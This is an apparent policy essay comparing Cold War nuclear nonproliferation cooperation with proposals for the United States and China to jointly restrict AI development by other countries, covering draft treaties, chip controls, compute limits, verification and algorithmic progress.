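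France and China already had the bomb when the two powers wrote the NPT. The treaty counts any country that tested before 1967 as a nuclear state, so both could join as nuclear states, but neither did until 1992. This is compatible with the theory, which deals mostly with stopping new nuclear states, but it shows the limits of collusion, because the superpowers recognized the two countries whose disobedience had supposedly brought them together. Washington had not treated France very consistently either. Kennedy had offered it missiles for its nuclear warheads if it would join the multilateral force.

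Critics have also disputed the theory's account of how the cooperation began. Miller argues that China's test led to the NPT and that France's behavior had little to do with it. He points out that Coe and Vaynman say American deliberations after the Chinese test led Washington to drop the multilateral force. Coe answers that Kennedy was already tightening policy in 1961, after France's first test and well before China's, but Miller attributes those changes to Kennedy's views and to fears about West Germany and China. The timing of the 1966 compromise favors Miller, since France had been testing for six years by then and the newer evidence concerned China and India.

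Nuti doubts that allied disobedience was the main cause for either power. He thinks that once the Soviet Union could destroy American cities, both governments had to make the confrontation in Europe safer, and that for Moscow the problem was always Germany. His view fits the Soviet diplomat's remark about the treaty and Khrushchev's list of requests to Harriman in July 1963, which was largely about Europe.

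### American pressure as the rival explanation

Other scholars credit the slow spread of nuclear weapons mostly to American influence over countries that depended on the United States. The historian Francis Gavin calls the American methods "strategies of inhibition." They included treaties, threats and promises of protection, and he ranks inhibition with containing communism and promoting open markets as a main aim of American policy since 1945. On this view, cooperation with Moscow was one method among several. Anderson, Bell and Tretter (2023), in *The End of Inhibition?*, also put American power at the center of their explanation.

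Miller's version is easier to test. He argues that sanctions stop a nuclear program when the threat is credible and the target depends on the United States for trade, aid or troops. Congress made the threat more credible in the late 1970s with laws that required sanctions against countries taking certain steps toward a bomb. The main effect of sanctions is hard to see, because a leader who expects them to hurt will never start a program. The sanctions Washington imposes fall mostly on leaders who have decided they can withstand them, so sanctions look less effective than they are.

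South Korea and Taiwan are Miller's strongest cases. Both relied on American protection and tried to acquire the means to make a bomb, and Washington stopped them without needing Soviet help. In his statistical work, dependence on the United States and membership in the NPT each reduce the odds that a country will pursue nuclear weapons. He concedes that he has few records of what the governments under pressure were thinking, so some may have given up for other reasons.

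Coe thinks this account does not explain why Washington could not have armed a few reliable friends and stopped everyone else. The United States managed to stop most other countries even after China, India and Israel had the bomb, so countries evidently did not have to follow when a neighbor got one. Coe answers that Moscow would have armed its friends in return. Miller's own book has some evidence for this, including American fears that a South Korean bomb would lead the Soviets or the Chinese to arm North Korea.

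The two accounts conflict less than the debate over them suggests. American pressure better explains which countries gave up their weapons programs, since South Korea and Taiwan had a protector with the means to punish them and India did not. Soviet cooperation better explains why the rule applied to friends of both sides, and why a country that Washington had turned down could not go to Moscow for a bomb. But Washington deserves more of the credit for the results, because most of the countries with the money and engineers to build a bomb in the 1960s were American allies or neutral, and restraining them fell mostly to Washington.

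### Where cooperation held and where it failed

Restraint lasted longest when a country depended on one of the two powers and that power had no more urgent use for the country. West Germany met both conditions. Pakistan depended on American money and weapons in the 1980s, but Washington needed Pakistan more. Nuti compares nonproliferation to a luxury, which both superpowers pursued only when nothing else was pressing. The comparison fits India in 1974 well but is a little strong, since Washington made a sacrifice when it gave up the multilateral force while the Cold War was still going on.

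Whether the two powers cooperated also depended on what they had to agree on. CNA compares the 1966 compromise on NATO with two earlier American attempts at nuclear cooperation with Moscow, and concludes that cooperation is more likely to last when neither side expects to gain an advantage over the other, both look years ahead, and cheating is hard to hide. The 1966 deal left the military balance in Europe much as it was. A jointly run fleet or a test in the Kalahari would have been impossible to conceal, while an enrichment plant was much easier to keep closed to outsiders.

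China in 1963 met almost none of these conditions. It no longer depended on Moscow, had never depended on Washington, and had already built its main plants. The controls could add to its political isolation, as Khrushchev wanted, but could not force it to stop. They had more influence on which countries came next. According to CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, there were four nuclear states in 1963 and nine today, although dozens of countries could build a bomb.

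Several of the conditions behind that result have since weakened. Petrovics (2026) writes that cooperation among the United States, Russia and China against the spread of nuclear weapons has faltered in recent years. NPT members ended their 2026 review conference without an agreed statement, despite four drafts from its president. BASIC, a nuclear policy think tank, says a major reason was a dispute over how to describe Iran's obligations and its failure to comply with inspections.

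## Proposals for the United States and China to limit AI development by others

Since 2023 several writers have proposed that the United States and China work together to keep dangerous artificial intelligence away from other countries and from terrorists. Two of the plans allow for force, up to attacks on computing sites. Neither government is known to have adopted the idea. So far they have agreed to discuss AI and to warn each other about accidents involving it.

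The proposals rely mainly on controlling computer chips. To train a modern AI model, developers use specialized chips to process enormous amounts of data and adjust the billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, that determine how the model behaves. Compute, the computing capacity for training and running AI, is easier to control than ideas because only a few companies can make the best chips, and frontier AI (the most capable systems of the day) needs thousands of them. Engineers count training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single arithmetic steps.

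*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) argues that a deal between the two countries would have to cover everyone else. It estimates that if the United States alone stopped developing AI, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China stopped too but nobody restrained the rest of the world, someone else would probably catch up within a couple of years. These are rough guesses, but the paper proposes a halt that could last for decades, so even a much longer delay would not be enough.

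### The main proposals

Henry Kissinger, who had dealt with the Soviet threats against China in 1969, made an early version of the argument with the political scientist Graham Allison in *The Path to AI Arms Control* (2023). They wrote that only the United States and China could train the most sophisticated models, and that this gave the two countries a "narrow window" to agree on rules. They recalled that Washington and Moscow had shared an interest in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. They proposed a mild plan in which the two presidents would talk privately, partly about how each kept its companies from "exporting risks," with advice from scientists in both countries. Later negotiations would set up an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency.

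They rejected a ban on AI because it would require leading states to give up some sovereignty, and they thought no great power had ever forgone a technology that a rival might use to threaten its survival. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), by contrast, offered a treaty text for a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, also opposes a moratorium. They expect rival states to deter one another from racing to superintelligence (AI vastly better than humans at nearly all mental tasks) by threatening to sabotage any such attempt, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. They also want the major powers to keep advanced chips and dangerous models from "rogue actors," meaning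 terrorist groups and small pariah states.

Scher and his coauthors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley that has turned from technical research toward policy since 2023. They drafted a full treaty to stop anyone from building superintelligence until it is safe to do so. They start from the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, that building superintelligence with "anything remotely like current techniques" would lead to human extinction. Scher and his coauthors think even a 10 percent chance of this would justify a halt, so a government could support the treaty without accepting the book's whole argument.

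| Proposal | Who sets the limit | What they would monitor | What happens to a violator | Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kissinger and Allison | The two presidents, then countries with advanced AI programs | Left open | No penalty | None |
| Hendrycks and colleagues, on rival states | Each state judges for itself | Rivals' AI projects | Sabotage | Yes, if milder sabotage fails |
| Hendrycks and colleagues, on rogue actors | Mostly national governments | Chips and model weights | Fines, prosecution, loss of chip supplies | None in the chip controls |
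| Scher and colleagues | A council of the United States and China | Chips, training and researchers | Sanctions, then sabotage or attack | Yes, as a last resort |

### Limits and monitoring

The MIRI draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. The ban would rule out new models on the scale of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that took roughly 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. The draft sets the limit this low because nobody knows how much training would make a model dangerous.

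Anyone with computing power above that of 16 H100s, an advanced Nvidia chip, would have to keep the chips in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Together they can perform about 1.58 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. If they run at half that speed, reaching the banned level takes

10²⁴ ÷ (0.5 × 1.58 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 1.26 × 10⁸ seconds,

or about four years. The same chips would reach 10²² FLOP in about fifteen days. A small hidden cluster could therefore carry out a run that needed approval, but a banned one would be impractically slow.

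This protection would weaken as training methods improved. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. After four years at that rate, a model that now takes 10²⁴ FLOP would take about 1.2 × 10²², and the hidden cluster could train it in eighteen days. The draft therefore also bans research that would make AI more capable or reduce the compute needed to train it. This ban is probably the hardest part to enforce. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top companies have around 5,000 researchers, and suggest interviewing them, tracking where they work and placing auditors in some organizations. They admit that a few people with ordinary computers might escape notice.

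The United States and China would be the first members of the treaty's Executive Council, and either could veto the decisions of its technical staff. If the council suspected a secret site, it could order an inspection, and the host country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours. But the order would require consensus, so Washington or Beijing could block an inspection on its own territory or in a friendly country. The draft treaty partly makes up for this by letting both governments gather their own intelligence and giving them everything the technical staff collect.

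For advanced chips, Hendrycks and colleagues would leave more to each government, and the two countries would follow similar rules without a shared authority to enforce them. Sellers would need licenses that named the buyer, and buyers would report any resale or move. Officials would check the chips' locations against the records, and the chips themselves could report where they were. Hendrycks and colleagues think that if the United States began to guard its chips like fissile material, it might persuade China to do the same.

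Chip controls do little about open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone with enough computers can run and alter them. No one can recall a model after its release. Hendrycks and his coauthors therefore suggest an international agreement against publishing any model with the skills of an expert virologist.

### Countries outside the agreement

The MIRI draft is stricter than the NPT toward countries that stay out. Only members could own chips or chip factories that might lead to superintelligence if unsupervised. The draft expects most countries to join because of American and Chinese influence and because members would keep access to AI for permitted uses. Sanctions could persuade reluctant countries. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips but could probably not join as a state, so the draft suggests copying the arrangement under which Taiwan accepts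 international nuclear inspections without belonging to the NPT.

Under Article I of the draft treaty, each member promises that it "assists, or does not impede, reasonable measures" by other members to prevent superintelligence in countries outside the treaty. The United States and China could therefore enforce the ban together, or one could act while the other acquiesced. Kennedy had wanted to put a similar choice to Khrushchev in 1963 over China's nuclear program. Washington and Beijing would make the promise before they knew which country it would apply to. That might make it easier to sign, but either might regret it if the country turned out to be a friend.

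Hendrycks and colleagues say less about capable countries that are neither pariahs nor superpowers, such as Britain or India. Their chip controls are not aimed at such countries. But they write that a state can expect sabotage if "any" rival thinks its project too risky, and this could apply to a middle-sized country as well as to China. Such a country would be less able to threaten sabotage in return, so the deterrence would be less mutual.

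### Sabotage and force

Under MAIM, a government would begin by spying on a rival's project and could then secretly disrupt its training. If that failed, it could turn to open cyberattacks, and then to physical attacks on data centers, though the authors think these would probably be unnecessary. The last step would be wider hostilities. MAIM needs no treaty, because each state decides for itself when to act. The two superpowers mainly threaten each other, so it is not a form of joint enforcement. MIRI's earlier paper *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) likewise treats "Threat of Sabotage" as a separate kind of regime and examines how likely and how stable it would be.

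Hendrycks and his coauthors mention the American debate over China's nuclear program in half a sentence, citing Burr and Richelson. They write that the United States "seriously pondered crippling" the program, and they pair this with Bertrand Russell's proposal for preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union to show that fear of a rival's growing strength can lead people to consider an attack. The example supports that point, but it gives less support to their stronger claim that states "will act to disable" threatening AI projects, since Washington considered an attack and decided against it.

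They do not mention in that passage that Kennedy sought Moscow's cooperation. The MIRI authors also leave China out of their precedents for using force, which include the 1998 bombing of Iraq, after it failed to comply with UN weapons inspections, and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran in June 2025. Neither passage compares Kennedy's approach to Khrushchev with a joint US–Chinese effort on AI.

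The MIRI draft calls the use of force "Protective Actions," which include sabotage by cyberattack, seizing chips, and military strikes on AI hardware. Except in an emergency, a government would first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. It would have to explain publicly what it was attacking and when it would stop, and it could not use the attack to take territory or overthrow a government. Other members would promise not to retaliate. The draft argues that a clear threat deters better and that written rules make abuse easier to restrain.

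But the rules give the attacker wide discretion. A single member could act on what it considered "credible evidence," and the council would review the attack afterwards. The council works by consensus, so the United States or China could presumably block a finding against itself. The draft also assumes that anyone who trains a model above the limit without permission is trying to build superintelligence. A country outside the treaty that trained a model the size of DeepSeek-R1 could therefore become a target, although the attacker would still have to show that force was necessary and proportionate.

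The draft describes such attacks as "pre-emptive" self-defense. Most would be preventive strikes, like the proposed attacks on China's nuclear plants.

### US–China talks on AI

American and Chinese officials have been discussing much less ambitious steps. The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) traces the talks to a meeting between the two governments near San Francisco in 2023. Four people who attended a follow-up in Switzerland in 2024 said the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and complained about export controls. That November, the two governments agreed in Peru to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

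Donald Trump's administration showed little interest in continuing the talks until the spring of 2026. Then the American AI company Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at breaking into computer systems, which alarmed both governments. Trump and Xi Jinping agreed at a summit in Beijing in May to start new talks on AI safety, as Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*.

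*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) quotes the two short official texts from the countries' next summit, in Washington in September. Neither quoted passage mentions AI development in other countries or any limit on training. The White House announced a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits," with the next exchange due by November, and a channel for communicating about incidents. China's State Council confirmed both steps a day later. The main difference is that the White House wrote "SI," for super intelligence, Trump's preferred name for AI.

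US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two governments to share their best methods for testing advanced models before release, in a speech that Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reported on 11 November. He also said they were setting up the channel so that each could promptly warn the other of a serious incident.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC the next day that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions and not to let AI take major military action on its own. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks includes this agreement. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes a report by China's state news agency that Xi called more generally for AI to remain "under human control." None of these accounts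 describes a separate session of the new dialogue, so the presidents' meeting may have been the exchange they had promised for November.

Press accounts suggest that the incident channel still needs much work. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on which ones to report to each other. An investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* asked whether a stolen model or a market crash would count as an incident, and who would answer at each end.

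In the statements these reports quote, neither government proposes restraining AI in a third country. In the closest remark, Bessent said that Trump and Xi had discussed at length how to curb the spread of nuclear weapons, according to Minval Politika's *Трамп и Си обсудили ограничения на применение искусственного интеллекта в военных целях*, a Russian-language report on the CNBC interview.

The United States already restricts chip exports to third countries without China's involvement, partly to keep the chips from reaching China. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened its checks on chip exports to several countries and restricted Chinese companies' remote access to AI chips, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. A joint scheme would therefore require China to help run controls of which it is a main target. Trump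 told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted regulations, but he said at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation." He may have meant that each country should write its own rules.

### The case against agreements with Beijing

*Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) argues that China would sign an AI agreement and then cheat. Michaela Dodge works at the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, and Michael Hochberg is a physicist who has founded chip companies. They argue that American courts and agencies would make American companies obey a treaty, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure Chinese companies did not. They compare this to German behavior under the Treaty of Versailles and Soviet behavior during the Cold War. They also think China would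 gain from any rule that slowed the leader, because it is behind in both models and chips.

The MIRI researchers argue that inspections and independent American and Chinese intelligence would guard against cheating. They accept that their treaty would give up the American lead, but they think racing is more dangerous. Dodge and Hochberg think no inspections could work, which would undermine the MIRI proposal. They argue that the same AI model can draft a legal brief and then a fraudulent email without changing anything an inspector could count, and that computing time, model weights and engineers cannot be inspected or capped.

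This is a good objection to a treaty that tries to regulate how people use AI. It is weaker against a limit on large training runs, which need thousands of specialized chips. It also fits badly with the article's own plan, in which the United States and its allies would deny China, Russia, Iran and North Korea everything from chips to cloud services, including "the chips already in the wild." To do that, Washington would have to know where the chips were. According to the article, Claude, Anthropic's AI model, largely wrote the section containing both arguments, and the authors edited it.

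Dodge and Hochberg show that the present controls leak. Singapore charged three men in 2025 over servers that allegedly contained restricted Nvidia chips, and a Reuters review found at least eleven Chinese organizations seeking restricted chips through cloud services. Leaks would weaken a joint scheme, but they also weaken a plan for the United States to deny China chips on its own. Dodge and Hochberg cite estimates that the West's advantage in chipmaking could last five to ten years. After that, China could supply other countries itself, and Washington might need China's help to restrain them. According to Mint, Bessent has said that China is ordering few of Nvidia's H200 chips because it is developing its own.

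Most of their case concerns limits on China's own AI. An agreement to restrain only third parties would need less trust, since each power could monitor the other countries itself and might want the limit anyway, though China could still secretly help a friendly country. Their objection applies least to the chip controls that Hendrycks and colleagues propose against terrorists, because neither government wants terrorists to have dangerous AI. It applies most to the MIRI treaty, which would bind both powers as well as everyone else.

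Jake Sullivan, national security adviser to President Joe Biden, told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap." Dodge and Hochberg suspect Chinese proposals for much the same reason. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, thinks Trump is more willing to talk because Trump is confident that the United States is ahead. But Chan told The Straits Times that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future."

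Other defenders of the talks see a smaller benefit that does not depend on Beijing keeping its promises. Former American officials told Chow that talks give Washington a better view of China's progress and weaknesses in AI. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September agreement may be close to the most that relations now allow, according to VOA. He still thinks dialogue could help both governments understand the risks and build some confidence. These are good reasons to keep talking, but they do not show that the two governments would act together against anyone else. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their treaty does not yet exist and suggest working toward it in stages, starting with the kind of confidence-building McGuire describes.

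## How far the nuclear record applies to AI

The nuclear record suggests that two rivals can make a third party keep a limit when six conditions hold:

- Both fear the same thing at the same time.
- They can see the program they want to stop.
- Stopping it gains useful time.
- Neither is protecting the third party.
- Each can pay the other's price without losing allies.
- They accept limits themselves.

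Washington and Moscow met few of these conditions over China in 1963. The United States and China would start with an advantage, because few companies can make AI chips. But they are competing over the technology they would be withholding from others, which makes several of the other conditions harder to meet.

### A common fear

Washington was most alarmed about the Chinese bomb around 1963, and Moscow in 1969. But the American and Chinese governments were alarmed at the same time in the spring of 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos. Models that anyone can download have since acquired some of Mythos's skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a collection of findings from a research institute that tracks AI, includes an October test of GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. The model turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes,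 for roughly $1,000 each. Criminals could use such a model against Chinese banks as easily as American ones, so both governments have reason to worry about who gets it.

Neither the United States nor China has as much reason to worry about a third country's AI program. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs records that 72 percent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, leaving about 18 percent for all other countries. When Epoch AI counted only large computing clusters in May 2025, it found about three-quarters of the capacity in the United States and 15 percent in China.

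Even a small share is a lot of computing, however. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts the world total at 17.1 million H100-equivalents, a unit that expresses each AI chip's computing power as a multiple of one H100's. A country with 1 percent of that total would have 171,000. If it could link them all and run them at half speed, it could carry out 10²⁶ operations in about two weeks, a hundred times the level at which the MIRI draft treaty would ban a training run. The country would be far behind the leaders but could still build an AI system that worried them.

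The two leaders have more to fear from each other. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a hypothetical scenario in which an American company builds an AI system that can do almost all remote work, and China threatens war unless American development slows down. The two governments then sign an agreement that applies mostly to the United States, where about 80 percent of the chips are. The real chip figures make China's fear believable. Given those figures, the two governments' fears could also diverge again, since a growing American lead would alarm Beijing and reassure Washington.

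### Seeing the program

American analysts had photographs of China's main nuclear plants but misread them. A large AI data center is easier to find and measure. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* tracks the construction of one in Inner Mongolia. Satellite images show land clearing in October 2023. By June 2025 the fans on some cooling towers were moving, a sign that the first building was in use. By August 2026 the site had computing power equal to an estimated 81,000 H100 chips and used 170 megawatts. At half its peak speed, it could carry out 10²⁶ operations in about a month.

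Anyone watching the site had about twenty months' warning before the first building opened. But the images show much less about what the computers are doing. A building used to train a banned model would have much the same cooling towers as one used to answer customers' questions. Even to estimate the number of chips, Epoch needed company disclosures and a reported figure for how full the racks were. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* therefore recommends satellite images as one of several methods for checking an AI agreement.

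Public coverage is also incomplete. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covers an estimated 44 percent of the world's AI compute, at 86 sites. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, researchers first learn of sites from company announcements, news reports, databases and social media, so they could miss a site whose owner kept it secret. Intelligence agencies would presumably find more.

Chips are harder to track than buildings. Epoch estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. Its median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the compute in China. The high estimate is more than five times the low one, even though Washington badly wants to stop this trade. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth only about $13.4 million, that went to Hong Kong and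 mainland China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia. C4ADS thinks its findings almost certainly understate the trade.

The two powers would probably see more of a very large training run than Kennedy's analysts saw of China's nuclear program. They would see much less of a small cluster, and almost nothing of research into better algorithms. *The Path to AI Arms Control* similarly argues that nuclear weapons were objects each side could count, while the main advances in AI happen in people's minds.

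### How much time a limit would gain

Robert Johnson thought an attack would delay the Chinese bomb by four or five years at most. China would then have had to rebuild the same kind of plant. A country that cannot get enough AI chips can instead wait until the same capability needs fewer of them, because developers keep finding algorithms and data that reduce the training required.

Suppose a capability takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today. If the compute needed falls to a third each year, then after four years it takes

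10²⁶ ÷ 3⁴ ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

If it falls to a sixth each year, the figure after four years is 10²⁶ ÷ 6⁴, or about 8 × 10²² FLOP. Running at half speed, the sixteen H100s that the MIRI draft leaves unmonitored would need about five years for the first run but less than four months for the second.

Both rates have some support, and so do much faster ones. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) cites Ho and colleagues' estimate of 3 times a year, which covers only pre-training, the first main stage of training, from 2012 to 2023. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives a central estimate of 6 times a year, within a range of 1 to 50. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of 10 times a year, with an 80 percent chance that the true rate is between 2 and 50. MIRI's own estimate, based on models from 2023 to 2025,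 is 16 or 60 times a year, depending on how the results are averaged.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Needed after four years, starting from 10²⁶ FLOP | Time until it falls to 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times (Ho and colleagues) | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 4.2 years |
| 6 times (*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*) | 8 × 10²² | 2.6 years |
| 10 times (Epoch AI) | 10²² | 2.0 years |
| 16 times (MIRI, median) | 1.5 × 10²¹ | 1.7 years |
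| 60 times (MIRI, weighted average) | 8 × 10¹⁸ | 1.1 years |

The last column is log 100 ÷ log(yearly factor), since 10²⁶ is a hundred times the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴.

These rates are very uncertain. Companies often keep their training compute secret, and models soon reach the maximum score on any given test, so researchers have few long data series. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* had enough data on only three families of models, all from Meta, and estimated a rate of about 4 times a year from one family and 20 from another. MIRI drew lines through the models that reached each level of ability with the least compute. Epoch warns that such lines often depend on a handful of models and have produced figures as absurd as 30,000 times a year. Still, MIRI's measure is the most relevant to a joint limit, because it tracks how quickly latecomers can match a level of ability that someone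 else has already reached.

A third party with few chips might gain less than these rates imply. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that new methods help large training runs much more than small ones. An earlier estimate was that efficiency rose 22,000-fold in ten years, but the paper puts the gain for runs of 10¹⁶ FLOP at perhaps 20-fold. Its experiments went no higher than 10¹⁸ FLOP, far below the runs that a treaty would ban, so governments should not rely on this finding.

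A limit set in FLOP therefore becomes looser every year unless someone lowers it. If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold each year, the 10²⁴ FLOP limit would have to drop to about 8 × 10²⁰ after four years to keep banning the same capabilities. Sixteen H100s could finish a run of that size in just over a day, and a limit that low would also ban a lot of harmless work. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) says controls on compute would probably become unworkable if a single consumer graphics card could train a dangerous model. Barnett works at MIRI, which wants a halt, but that does not affect the arithmetic.

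Denying chips would still gain some time. If the compute needed falls by a factor of 3 each year, a country with a hundredth of what it needs has to wait 4.2 years with no new chips. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of chips sold worldwide has been growing 2.5 times a year. If the country's stock of chips also grows at that rate, it waits only 2.3 years, so chip controls gain 1.9 years. If the compute needed falls by a factor of 6 each year, the controls gain only about 0.9 years.

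A year could be worth having if people used it well. The Firefox attacks, for example, exploited flaws whose fixes had been published but had not yet reached users' computers. Software makers with early access to a powerful model could use even a few months to find and repair such flaws.

The delay also depends on what the two leaders do. The rates in the table come from years when the top companies spent heavily on research, published some of it, and released models that others could learn from. If the United States and China stopped this work, everyone else would probably progress more slowly. If they continued it and restrained only others, each leaked advance would shorten the delay. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests guarding algorithms and data, citing as a precedent the American law of 1954 that makes bomb designs secret by default. According to the paper,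 this should delay restricted research at first, but would give no lasting assurance that the research has not advanced.

### Protectors and customers

Moscow still had an alliance with China in 1963, and Washington eased pressure on Pakistan over its nuclear program in the 1980s. A country that hosts AI data centers may have a similar protector, and may also have a powerful customer.

Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) own 71 percent of the world's AI compute. If China demanded that a third country shut down a data center, that data center might well belong to an American company, though its owner could also be Chinese. Megaspeed, reportedly the largest importer of Nvidia hardware in Southeast Asia, brought in $4.6 billion worth between 2022 and 2025, and C4ADS found that it has a complicated set of owners who may have ties to China.

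Malaysia is an example of how hard it can be to tell whom a host country is serving. According to Epoch, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch considers the gap consistent with smuggling. If servers are being smuggled to China, a crackdown on Malaysian chip traders would mainly hurt Chinese buyers, and Beijing would have little reason to help with it.

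Barnett thinks the United States and China could each bring their own allies into an agreement, as Washington did with West Germany, though he says this would become harder if more countries stayed independent of both. It is hard to predict how far either government would go to protect a country that hosts its companies' data centers. The difficulty is most obvious with Taiwan, which makes most of the chips, depends on American support, and is claimed by China.

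### The price

Kennedy considered giving up the multilateral force in exchange for Soviet help, but Rusk thought the allies were too deeply involved in it. Today, China would most likely ask for chips in return for its cooperation, since its delegation complained about export controls when the US and Chinese governments discussed AI in 2024. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that if the United States sold China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026, China would gain more AI computing power than it could produce for itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest.

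Giving up the NATO fleet barely changed the balance between the superpowers. But a large chip sale would shift the balance between the United States and China, so it would fail CNA's test that neither side should expect to gain an advantage.

Selling China the best American chips could also offend allies. The controls on China depend on foreign companies, many of them in allied countries, that make advanced memory and chipmaking machines. Those companies have lost Chinese orders, and they and their governments would probably object if Washington allowed such sales while they kept to the controls.

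*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* mentions smaller inducements for China, such as access to the previous generation of American models or a share of the economic gains. Allies would probably mind these less, especially if they got the same terms. Washington would also want something from Beijing, perhaps that Chinese companies stop publishing their most capable models. China would then have to disappoint foreign users who had come to rely on those models.

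### Limits on the enforcers

Under the NPT, the superpowers kept their own arsenals but agreed not to give nuclear weapons to their allies, and most other countries accepted this. The United States and China might prefer a similar arrangement, in which they kept developing AI and stopped others from doing so. It would work less well for AI because a better American model can make it cheaper for others to build one like it, whereas advances in American warheads did not make a bomb cheaper for Egypt to build.

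So far neither country is limiting its computing. Chip sales are still growing fast, and Epoch expects Horinger to reach 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028.

The leaders could also speed up progress by having AI do the research. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, asks whether this could keep AI progress accelerating without more chips or researchers. For that to happen, AI would have to take over more research tasks fast enough and do each task with less and less computing. Progress kept accelerating in 49 percent of Tadepalli's simulations. Tadepalli treats that figure as a sign of how uncertain the answer is, and finds that it depends most on the speed of efficiency gains. If an American or Chinese laboratory reached this point, anyone who copied its methods could catch up faster than past rates suggest.

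The MIRI draft avoids the problem by limiting the two powers as well, but they would then have to check on each other. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) examines whether anyone could verify such an agreement and, if so, whether states would accept the monitoring. Barnett cites as a precedent the START treaties, under which Washington and Moscow let each other inspect nuclear sites despite deep distrust. He doubts that today's leaders would accept similar inspections and expects military data centers to be the hardest to monitor. Governments that expected a ban might also stockpile chips before it took effect.

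CNA recommends inspections thorough enough to catch cheating in time, but not so thorough that they enable spying. The United States failed to persuade Moscow that it had struck this balance in 1955, when the Soviets rejected Eisenhower's proposal that each side let the other photograph its territory from the air. Inspectors in a data center might learn even more, since the models and training methods inside are the secrets a rival most wants. As a last resort, Barnett proposes that states disconnect their chips and let the other side's inspectors confirm that the chips have no power. This would reveal few secrets, but the owners would lose all use of the chips.

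### Three kinds of third party

The conditions apply differently to a state near the frontier, a small state that hosts data centers, and a company or group that uses open-weight models.

The closest parallel to China in 1963 would be a state near the AI frontier with its own engineers, a large stock of chips and no need to obey either power. By 1963 Moscow had no more aid to withdraw from China, and a state that had already bought its chips would be in a similar position. It would still need new chips to keep up with the leaders, but the delay calculation suggests that a few years with its existing stock might be enough to reach today's level.

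No country outside the two leaders fits this description well. The closest match is China, which is building its own chip industry because Washington restricts its supplies, much as it continued its nuclear program after the Soviets left. The joint plans would therefore make China an enforcer, even though it is the country that most resembles the target of the 1963 soundings.

A small host state is more like the countries that the NPT restrained. It needs foreign chips and often foreign companies to run them, and its large data centers are easy to see. It might accept inspections in exchange for chips, much as countries without nuclear weapons accepted inspectors and expected peaceful nuclear technology in return. Barnett suggests selling small buyers access to computers over the internet instead of selling them chips, which would keep the hardware in a few large data centers that governments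 could track. The main danger is that one power might come to value the host too much to press it, as happened with Pakistan.

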